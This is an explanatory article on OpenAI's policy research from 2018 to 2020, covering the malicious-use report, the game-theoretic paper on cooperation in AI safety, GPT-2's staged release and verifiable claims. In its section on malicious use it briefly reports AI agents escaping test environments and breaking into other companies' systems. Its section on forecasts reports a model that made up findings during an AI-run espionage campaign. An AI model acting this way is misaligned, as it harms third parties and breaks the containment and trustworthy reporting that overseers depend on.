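# OpenAI's Policy Research on Malicious Use, Cooperation and Verifiable Claims, 2018–2020

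## Three publications and the team that wrote them

Between February 2018 and April 2020, OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in San Francisco, announced three pieces of policy research on its blog: a report on how criminals, governments and others could use AI to do harm, a paper on why competing AI companies may spend too little on safety, and a report on how outsiders could check what AI developers say about themselves.

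Each publication centers on one concept. The 2018 report is about malicious use, meaning use of AI intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. The 2019 paper is about cooperation on safety, in which competitors each keep up an acceptable level of safety work while competing in everything else. The 2020 report is about verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments.

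### OpenAI at the time

In his 2018 testimony to two congressional subcommittees (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the organisation as a non-profit whose mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. He used AGI to mean highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

OpenAI had three arms. The capabilities arm built AI systems, the safety arm worked on making them do what their operators intend, and the policy arm studied the social problems AGI would bring and passed information to policymakers. Brockman listed the malicious-use report as a recent product of the policy arm, along with its help on the AI Index, a project to measure progress in the field.

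Jack Clark, who contributed to all three publications, also testified to Congress that year. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) lists his title as Strategy and Communications Director. So at least one of the people doing policy research also handled OpenAI's public relations, which is relevant when reading the blog posts he signed.

In March 2019 the non-profit set up a company under its control that could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed limit, an arrangement OpenAI called "capped-profit". OpenAI's 2019 paper on commercial pressure came out four months later, just after OpenAI had taken on more of that pressure itself.

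### Three terms

A technology is *dual-use* if people can put it to both beneficial and harmful ends. (In a narrower sense, the term refers to peaceful and military ends.) Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, give as examples nuclear technology, cryptography, biological engineering and chemicals that could be used in weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), the post that announced their report, quotes an example from AI: surveillance tools can help catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens. Dual-use research is awkward for well-meaning researchers because the same tool can serve both purposes.

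*First-mover advantage* is the extra gain a company gets from being first to develop or release a product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes its usual sources. A patent or a well-kept secret lets the leader keep selling the better product. Existing customers find it hard to switch. The leader can also secure scarce inputs before anyone else, which in AI means hardware, data and research talent.

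Being first is not always an advantage, though. A company that enters later can build on the leader's research, knows more about the market and faces fewer surprises from regulators. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that entering later is often better than being first. They concede that their assumption of a first-mover advantage may be false for AI, and present the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, where being first is at least moderately valuable.

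A *race to the bottom* is a process in which competitors cut safety work one after another to avoid falling behind. Suppose several companies are building a similar system, and each gains more from finishing first than second. If one company drops some of its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to drop testing too. Once they all have, their relative positions are about the same as before, but every company has a riskier product.

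OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), the post that announced the paper, describes a hypothetical company with a very good image-recognition model. Its engineers have not yet properly evaluated how the model performs in the real world, but the company releases it anyway because a competitor might enter that part of the market first. The company would have much less reason to hurry if there were no first-mover advantage.

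### Two workshops and a paper

The 2018 report began at a workshop titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge chaired it. The participant list has 36 names, from universities and think tanks as well as Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

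The first day started with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Participants then split into groups and discussed possible attacks, followed by possible defences. A smaller group came back on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The organisers and their co-authors wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and some other experts.

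OpenAI announced the report on 20 February 2018, exactly a year after the workshop ended. The report has 26 authors from 14 institutions, counting each university once. Three of them, Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. The same three signed the blog post. Twelve authors, including both lead authors, held positions at Oxford or Cambridge, so the report was much more a product of those two universities than of OpenAI.

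The balance shifted soon afterwards because people who had attended the Oxford workshop kept joining OpenAI. Page and Amanda Askell had attended from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and Brundage from his Oxford institute. Page was at OpenAI by the time the report appeared, and Askell and Brundage were writing as OpenAI employees by July 2019.

They wrote the 2019 paper with Gillian Hadfield. It was a much smaller project than the 2018 and 2020 reports, with three authors, all of whom gave OpenAI as their affiliation. The paper is theoretical and has no new data. It reviews what economists and legal scholars know about product safety, presents a simple game between two companies, and offers four strategies for improving the odds of cooperation.

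OpenAI announced the paper, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, on 10 July 2019 in a post signed by Askell, Brundage and Clark. Clark did not co-write the paper, but he is thanked in it for feedback, and it cites some of his other work.

By then, work on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was already under way. The report traces its origins to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The 35 attendees came from universities, industry laboratories and civil society organisations, and included Askell, Hadfield, Brundage, Clark and Avin.

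The report was originally about trust in AI development as a whole, which proved too broad. Specialists drafted the sections on their own fields, outside reviewers commented on parts of the text, and the authors kept narrowing the scope to what they knew about, until it covered only verifiable claims. They acknowledge that fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, that people of colour were under-represented, and that the report as a whole never went through formal peer review.

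OpenAI's announcement of the report, *Improving verifiability in AI development* (16 April 2020), gives the number of co-authors as 58, at 30 organisations. The 20 April version of the report has 59 names on it. Ten of those people listed OpenAI as an affiliation (Hadfield also listed the University of Toronto), and an eleventh, Jasmine Wang, did part of her work there.

Other organisations besides OpenAI also presented the report as their own work. The Partnership on AI, a membership body for companies and non-profits, had staff among the authors and published *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* (2020) on the same day. The Cambridge centre where Avin worked published *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2020) that day too.

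### How far the texts speak for OpenAI

Brundage and colleagues warn in a footnote to the 2018 report that not all workshop participants necessarily endorse all of the findings. Strictly, that covers only the people who attended the Oxford workshop, but near the end of the report they add that many disagreements remain among the co-authors too. They do not say who disagreed about what, so a reader cannot tell which parts Clark, Page and Amodei would have defended.

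Brundage and colleagues go further in the disclaimer on the 2020 report, where they write that being listed as an author does not imply endorsement of everything in it. The exception is the five corresponding authors, who answer for the whole report. Two of them, Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, were affiliated with OpenAI. For the other OpenAI authors on the title page, including Clark and Askell, authorship shows only that they contributed something.

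The 2019 paper has no such disclaimer, and with three authors it hardly needs one, but it is still not a statement of company policy. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI in the same way they cite their other sources, as something that "OpenAI (2018) have stated". The promise comes from the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's published statement of principles, which is the place to look for the company's commitments. Brockman told Congress that the Charter "commits us" to it.

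The blog posts fall in between. OpenAI published them under its own name, and they use "we" for the organisation, but OpenAI promises very little in them. In the 2018 post it picked out practices from computer security, such as deliberately trying to break one's own systems, that AI researchers "should consider implementing in our own research". It also mentioned two years of work on internal policies but did not describe them. The 2019 post consists of advice to the industry in general.

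OpenAI came closest to a pledge in the 2020 announcement, where it wrote that it "will be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future". It did not say which of the ten it would adopt, or when. The statement is too vague for anyone to show that OpenAI broke it, which is odd in an announcement of a report about claims that outsiders can check.

### How one text led to the next

Only Brundage co-wrote all three texts, and ten people are named as authors on both large reports. The texts also overlap in subject. At the start of the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues exclude harm that arises between parties who mean no harm. Their first example is a race to the bottom on AI safety between groups seeking an advantage. They call such threats "real, important, and urgent". Excluding them is sensible in a report about attackers, but it leaves a large gap, because it omits the harm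 a company can do by releasing an unsafe system in a hurry.

The 2019 paper fills that gap by examining what would lead companies to keep up their safety work under competition. A good part of the answer is trust, meaning each company's confidence that the others will do their share. A company that expects its competitors to cut corners has little reason not to do the same. To trust one another, companies need to see something of what the others are doing. Askell and colleagues describe openness about beliefs, actions and plans as "critical to establishing trust generally".

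The 2019 paper accepts that companies should keep some things closed. It cites the 2018 report, among others, for the view that someone will have to decide what those things are as AI systems become more capable. Examples include private data and systems that are easy to misuse. Companies therefore need to be open enough for others to trust them, without helping attackers or giving away trade secrets. The paper suggests several ways to manage this, such as explaining decisions about what to publish, letting outsiders visit the laboratory, and paying people who find flaws. It also says that the field needs to discover new methods.

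Much of the 2020 report reads as an answer to that request. Brundage and colleagues take their definition of responsible AI development from the 2019 paper, and cite it again when warning that a lack of verifiable claims could start or worsen a race to the bottom. One question they want their mechanisms to answer is whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". The 2020 report also returns to the idea of paying people to find flaws, now as bounties for bias and safety problems. It recommends that every organisation developing AI attack its own systems, a practice the 2018 report had borrowed from computer security.

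The sequence was probably less tidy at the time than it looks in hindsight. The San Francisco workshop came three months before OpenAI announced the 2019 paper, and the paper's three authors all attended, so the two projects overlapped. Competition between companies is also only one of the reasons the 2020 paper gives for seeking verifiable claims. It puts first the people whom AI systems may harm, along with the governments and civil society groups that represent them, then the ability of these outsiders to demand more of developers, and last the race to the bottom.

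### Where the authors went

Among the OpenAI authors, Amodei and Clark left to help found a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021, and Askell went to work there too. Brundage stayed at OpenAI, where he led the Policy Research and AGI Readiness teams, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by IFP, a think tank where he is a fellow. He left in October 2024, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, and in January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that pushes for outside audits of AI companies.

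## Malicious use and how openly to share AI research

### What counts as malicious use

The 2018 report defines malicious use as use intended to compromise the security of others. This includes a fraudster who writes convincing emails with a language model, but not a bank whose lending model is unintentionally biased. Brundage and colleagues leave accidents to the field of AI safety, which tries to make systems do what their designers and users intend. They also exclude indirect threats, such as those that could come from mass unemployment.

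Brundage and colleagues rightly call their definition of malicious use loose. They judge harm from the victim's point of view, which works well for fraud and less well for surveillance. A government that monitors dissidents will say it is protecting security, and a terrorist whom the police catch is also worse off. Brundage and colleagues treat monitoring dissidents as malicious and catching terrorists as legitimate, so they rely on a judgement about which aims are legitimate that is not part of their definition.

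Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the two companies disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other companies' systems without anyone intending it, and that the European Commission may now investigate. This case is hard to classify because the break-ins were accidents by the definition, but the affected companies had intruders in their systems just as they would after a crime. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that cybersecurity risk no longer comes only from malicious people with better tools. The distinction between accidents and malicious use still matters for choosing a remedy, since keeping a model away from criminals does not prevent an accident in the developer's own tests.

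### From six properties to three changes

Brundage and colleagues derive their forecasts from six properties of AI:

- It is dual-use. A program that searches software for flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.
- It is efficient and scalable. A trained system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies will get more of the task done.
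- It can exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go.
- It can increase anonymity and psychological distance, because someone who automates an attack need not meet the victim.
- It spreads quickly. Software and papers are easier to get than hardware, and researchers often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks.
- It has new kinds of vulnerability, such as images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them.

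Brundage and colleagues infer from these properties that, without adequate defences, threats will change in three ways. Existing threats will expand because cheap systems let more people afford an attack, scalable ones let each attacker carry out more attacks, and the two together make more people worth attacking. Distance from the victim may also make some people more willing to attack. New threats will appear, either because a machine can do what no person can, such as steering every drone in a swarm, or because defenders have installed AI systems that attackers can fool. Finally, they expect the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI.

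Their main example is spear phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to the recipient. Tailored messages work better than generic ones, but someone has to research each target, so criminals have had to choose between scale and effectiveness. Cheap automation weakens that trade-off. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 5% of tailored messages succeed. If each costs $20 in skilled labour, the fraudster spends $400 per success, and the attack is profitable only when a victim loses more than that. If automation cuts the cost to 10 cents a message, the threshold falls to $2, or to $4 if the automated messages work half as well. Real thresholds are higher, because the calculation leaves out costs that AI may do little to reduce, such as those of moving stolen money and avoiding arrest.

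The report applies the same reasoning to three domains. In digital security, Brundage and colleagues expected automated phishing, voice impersonation and automated hacking. In physical security, they worried about terrorists repurposing commercial drones and robots, and about small groups doing damage that used to require an army. In political security, their scenarios included targeted propaganda, fabricated video and surveillance that lets a state find dissidents early. They thought the political dangers were greatest under authoritarian governments, which have more ways to use such tools and fewer limits on their use.

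The weak point of the argument is the phrase "without adequate defences", because most of the six properties also help defenders. For example, a company can train one spam filter and protect millions of people with it. Brundage and colleagues accept this and do not claim to know whether attackers or defenders will win, but they predict that protecting people from manipulation will be much harder than protecting computers from attack.

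### The proposals on openness

The report's four general recommendations are mild. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. More kinds of people should also take part in the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses and the general public.

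The proposals on openness were more contentious because AI researchers were used to publishing nearly everything. Brundage and colleagues offer them as questions for research and stress that openness has clear benefits.

The first is pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers consider what would happen if a capability became widely available and then decide how much to publish. They can publish anything from a rough description to source code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less they share, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which slows down honest users as well as criminals.

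Under central access, customers use a model through its provider's servers without receiving the model itself. The provider can limit how fast they use it and ban harmful uses in the contract. But a determined customer may be able to reconstruct much of the model from its answers. Central access also gives the provider power over everyone else, and some people at the Oxford workshop considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

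The third proposal is selective sharing, in which developers give hazardous capabilities only to organisations that meet certain conditions, such as good security or a willingness to accept inspections.

Brundage and colleagues warn that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than necessary, for instance when the real motive is competition. They want anyone who restricts publication to explain their reasons publicly so that others can judge them. This is good advice but hard to enforce, because a company that withholds a model protects both the public and its own revenue, and outsiders cannot easily tell which consideration was decisive.

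### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI put some of this into practice a year later with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On 14 February 2019, it announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full model because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version instead. OpenAI was not sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. Brundage, Clark and Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 report, were among those who signed the post.

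In May OpenAI adopted staged release, which means publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, while watching for misuse. It also used selective sharing, giving selected partners access to the larger versions before the public got them.

| 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers can experiment while the full model stays private |
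| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already build one like it |
| August | 774 million | Partners have begun studying misuse, and nobody has publicly released a full-size equivalent |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers find its text only slightly more credible, and there is no strong evidence of misuse |

The partners' research gave OpenAI some evidence. In August, OpenAI reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In November, OpenAI gave average credibility scores out of ten for three sizes of the model: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full version. Most of the measured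 gain had therefore come with the 774-million version, which was already public. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies after further training.

Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but thought a system in real use would need accuracy of 99.9% or better. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written. A detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 machine-written posts, but it would also wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

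Many researchers disliked OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics in language processing, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. Others thought the delay was futile. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious person could do the same. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. An essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make.

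By November OpenAI had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done it. The delay may have discouraged misuse, or the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI had no comparison case to show which was true, and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

Staged release influenced others. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that the software company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had explicitly adopted similar approaches. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, discusses GPT-2's release and recommends that outsiders audit models during a staged release. It also recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

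### When publication helps defenders

Much of the argument over GPT-2 drew on computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first denied that such models were dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that the danger was a reason to release them, so that researchers could build protections. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether the reasoning from computer security applies to AI.

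Publishing research helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It most helps those who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Who benefits also depends on what researchers release. A trained model is most useful to someone who cannot afford to train one, while a paper is more useful to an expert. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and should not excuse publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing.

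Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if it leads more people to work on a solution, if a solution exists, and if that solution can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet.

AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit that no software update can change. A detector might help, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant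 fraction of cases. Their conclusion leaves out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh that harm.

Their analysis does not always favour secrecy. When an AI system finds flaws in software, programmers can write and distribute fixes, so there is a good case for giving defenders the system first.

### Central access and open weights

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through an interface to its own servers. It argued that this made it easier to respond to misuse, since nobody can take back a released model. It also said openly that selling access would help pay for its research. The 2018 report had warned about this mixture of motives.

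By 2026 companies were combining central access with selective sharing. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The arrangement closely resembles the 2018 report's proposals, and Amodei and Clark were involved in both the report and Anthropic, but the resemblance does not prove that the proposals led to the arrangement.

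Selective sharing leaves a company to decide who counts as a defender. In May 2026 the European Commission was negotiating with private companies for access to their models. OpenAI was offering it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software flaws, while its talks with Anthropic about an earlier Mythos model were less advanced (Sharecast News, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment points out, however, that a state can abruptly change who has access to such models, whatever the developer's policy.

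Misuse is harder to control when developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as some do. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor use or block users. Leaks can have the same effect. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

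Central access therefore works only while the controlled models are well ahead of those anyone can download. In late 2026 the lead was some months. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released that December, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Restricting the best model can still give defenders time to prepare, but they have to act quickly.

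### How the forecasts held up

Brundage and colleagues considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, by about February 2023. They presented their scenarios as illustrations, not firm predictions. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they expected one soon.

Voice impersonation came early. The telephone fraud that Shevlane and Dafoe describe reached the news in 2019. Good evidence on spear phishing took longer. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 people in four groups and counted how many clicked a link. The rates were 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails with some human help. They first published these results in December 2024, as *Evaluating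 Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and reported a marked improvement on similar studies from the year before. The groups averaged about 25 people, too few to distinguish 54% from 56%, but the gap between those rates and 12% is large.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) later ran a much bigger experiment, testing automated messages on 7,700 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. According to Phishing Tackle's account of the study, personalised messages got nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each, compared with 10 cents in the invented example above. At a 5% success rate, the fraudster would break even by taking 60 cents from each victim.

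Both experiments support the prediction that AI would weaken the trade-off between scale and effectiveness, although they measured clicks rather than thefts. The defences that Czybik's team recommend also support Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism about social weaknesses, because none is a fix that one company can send to everybody. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin institute where some of the team work, lists putting less linkable personal information online, training people to expect personalised attacks, and assuming that some accounts will be compromised anyway.

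AI companies' threat reports describe real attackers. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. That matches the first predicted change, the expansion of existing threats. A month later Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded and the model sometimes made up its findings. The campaign is close to the automated hacking scenario in the 2018 report, but it came more than two years after the report's five-year period ended. Such reports cover only what a company notices among its own users, so they cannot show how common misuse is, especially misuse of models that people run themselves.

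AI-made political content is now easy to find. According to a count reported by Nieman Lab (2026), groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Many of these ads were not malicious in the report's sense, since campaigns also used AI as a cheap substitute for stock footage. Others were plainly deceptive, such as a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The effects of this content are still hard to measure, and spending figures do not show whether any of the ads changed a vote.

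The predictions about physical attacks are harder to assess. Armed groups were already using human-piloted drones before 2018, so a rise in drone attacks would not by itself show that AI had contributed. The forecast that attacks would become harder to trace is also hard to assess, because the attackers who best fit it are never identified.

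## Competition between companies and cooperation on safety

### What counts as cooperation

A company can also do harm without meaning to, by releasing a system before anyone has tested it properly. Askell and colleagues argue that competition can lead even a company that would rather be careful to do this. It can create a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

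"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" defines development as responsible if most people would tolerate the risk of harm and the evidence behind that risk estimate is also acceptable. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it does not.

Cooperating on safety requires much less than pausing AI development. A careful company may have to delay a release or abandon a project, but it can keep developing AI and competing. Cooperation also differs from a merger, which removes a competitor, and from collusion, in which companies agree to act in ways that cost their customers money. A price war is also a collective action problem, since the companies would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but customers benefit from it and antitrust law protects that kind of competition. Cutting safety work, by contrast,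 can hurt customers and bystanders as well as the companies.

### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that safety work takes time and money that a company may never recover. Testing and research use staff time and computing power, and a company may have to turn down profitable business, such as some uses of facial recognition. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

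Being first must also bring at least a moderate advantage. The race can be open-ended, as long as several companies are trying to stay ahead of one another and none has a lead the others can't close. A company that is far ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

The evidence on this premise is mixed. Competitors now catch up within months, which suggests that being first is worth less than if the leader could keep others out. But companies clearly value a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If that is right, companies sometimes sacrifice part of a valuable lead.

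The usual outside pressures for safety must also be too weak. Customers normally avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for damage, and regulators set minimum standards. With AI, customers can rarely judge how safe a system is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about the worst accidents. Regulators know less than the companies do, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

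Like AI companies, drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the consequences of failures. These pressures raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept. Governments have passed laws on AI safety since 2019, so the contrast with AI is weaker than it was, though a new model still faces nothing like the years of trials that a new drug does.

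Finally, the companies must prefer that everyone be careful. If they were happy with the risk, there would be no cooperation problem to solve, only a case for regulation. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies stated that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories know the industry well, but a company that would have cut corners anyway could also use competition as an excuse. Even if the companies are sincere, they may want less safety than the public does. Cooperation would then improve safety, but not to the level the public would choose.

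### A game between two companies

Askell and colleagues present the problem as a game in which two companies each choose whether to cooperate. One company's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | a | b |
| **It defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

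which is the same as

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b).

On the left is the expected gain from being careful when the other company is careful too. On the right is the expected loss from being careful alone. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, the company should cooperate when

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side cooperating at which it is worthwhile to cooperate oneself. (At exactly that probability the two choices are equally good.)

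With invented payoffs of a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 3, the threshold is 3 / (2 + 3), or 0.6. A company that thinks its competitor is 50% likely to be careful will cut corners, even though both would get 10 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. If being careful alone is less damaging, so that b is 2, the threshold falls to one third and the same company will cooperate, with its estimate still at 50%.

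Trust doesn't help if a company does better by defecting even when its competitor cooperates. With c = 12 and the other payoffs at their original values, a company certain that its competitor will cooperate gets 10 by cooperating and 12 by defecting. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both companies defect and get 3 each.

A penalty can change that. A penalty of 4 for defecting lowers c to 8 and d to −1, so cooperating is better whatever the other company does. With a penalty of 2.5, cooperating is better if a company thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, whereas without a penalty no amount of trust was enough. A regulator's penalty can therefore be useful even if it doesn't rule out any gain from defecting, provided the companies have some trust in one another.

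### Five factors and four strategies

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one term in the inequality. The examples come from OpenAI's post about the paper.

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to share methods |
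| Low exposure | b rises | Electronics makers that obey the EU's limits on lead lose little to one that does not, because it cannot sell there |
| Low advantage | c falls | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they do not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | d falls | An accident damages the reputation of a whole industry |

(A footnote in the paper swaps b and c, but the inequality gives the directions shown here.)

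The factors affect one another. When a company has more to gain from cooperating, its competitors have more reason to trust it, and their trust makes cooperation more attractive. One company's suspicion can also increase another's. In some unusual games, more trust makes a company less likely to cooperate, because it does best by being careless when the other is careful and careful when the other is careless.

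The paper recommends four strategies:

- Promote accurate beliefs about the risks and about how far companies' interests really conflict.
- Do joint research on problems that everyone has, such as safety benchmarks or the misuse of synthetic media.
- Open more of AI development to outside oversight, preferably step by step, so that no company has to reveal a lot before the others have revealed anything.
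- Reward high standards and penalise low ones, through reputation, money, the law, or benefits such as early access to new computing hardware.

Incentives to meet safety standards matter most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Accurate beliefs and openness help companies that have misjudged the payoffs or each other, but they do little when companies correctly believe they would gain by cheating. Joint research can help more in that case, because it can make safety work cheaper and so change the payoffs.

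### What the model leaves out

Askell and colleagues admit that companies in the model have only two choices, whereas real companies can be more or less careful. A company may also defect without deciding to, by cutting safety work without understanding the consequences. In the model, each company can see what the other is doing, but in practice it may be hard to tell whether anyone has broken an agreement.

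The game is also played only once. The authors think this makes the problem look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection. They make an exception for very rapid AI progress, when a company might gain so much from one defection that there would be no later round in which to punish it. That exception looks more relevant now that, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

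Trust becomes harder as the number of companies grows. If a company has four competitors and thinks each is 90% likely to be careful, independently of the others, then the probability that all four are careful is about 66%.

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, allows for more than two teams and lets each choose how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, teams take more risks when a competitor is close behind and when they have a stronger dislike of that competitor winning. The danger can also grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to take risks. This complicates the advice to be open, since companies can build trust by revealing their safety work but may reduce it by revealing how close they are to a breakthrough.

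### Three objections

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous, since people who believe they are in a race may start to behave accordingly. Askell and colleagues share some of this concern. To study a bad case, they treat companies as driven only by profit, but they say they do not find that plausible and warn that the assumption "can be self-fulfilling". In their model, a company that hears everyone else is about to cut corners will lower its estimate of p, the probability that others cooperate. The warning is strongest against claims that a race is inevitable, but keeping quiet about a real incentive to cut corners would be a mistake, because then nobody would try to change it.

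Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. The 2020 report on verifiable claims warns in an appendix that collaboration between competing laboratories can raise antitrust problems even when its purpose is beneficial. US courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others by their effect on competition. Companies that share a test for dangerous behaviour should therefore face fairly low legal risk. An agreement to delay new products is riskier because it resembles an agreement to restrict supply.

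Voluntary arrangements may also be too weak to change what companies do. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. The chemical industry had a programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider INPO the more successful, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor INPO and impose meaningful sanctions.

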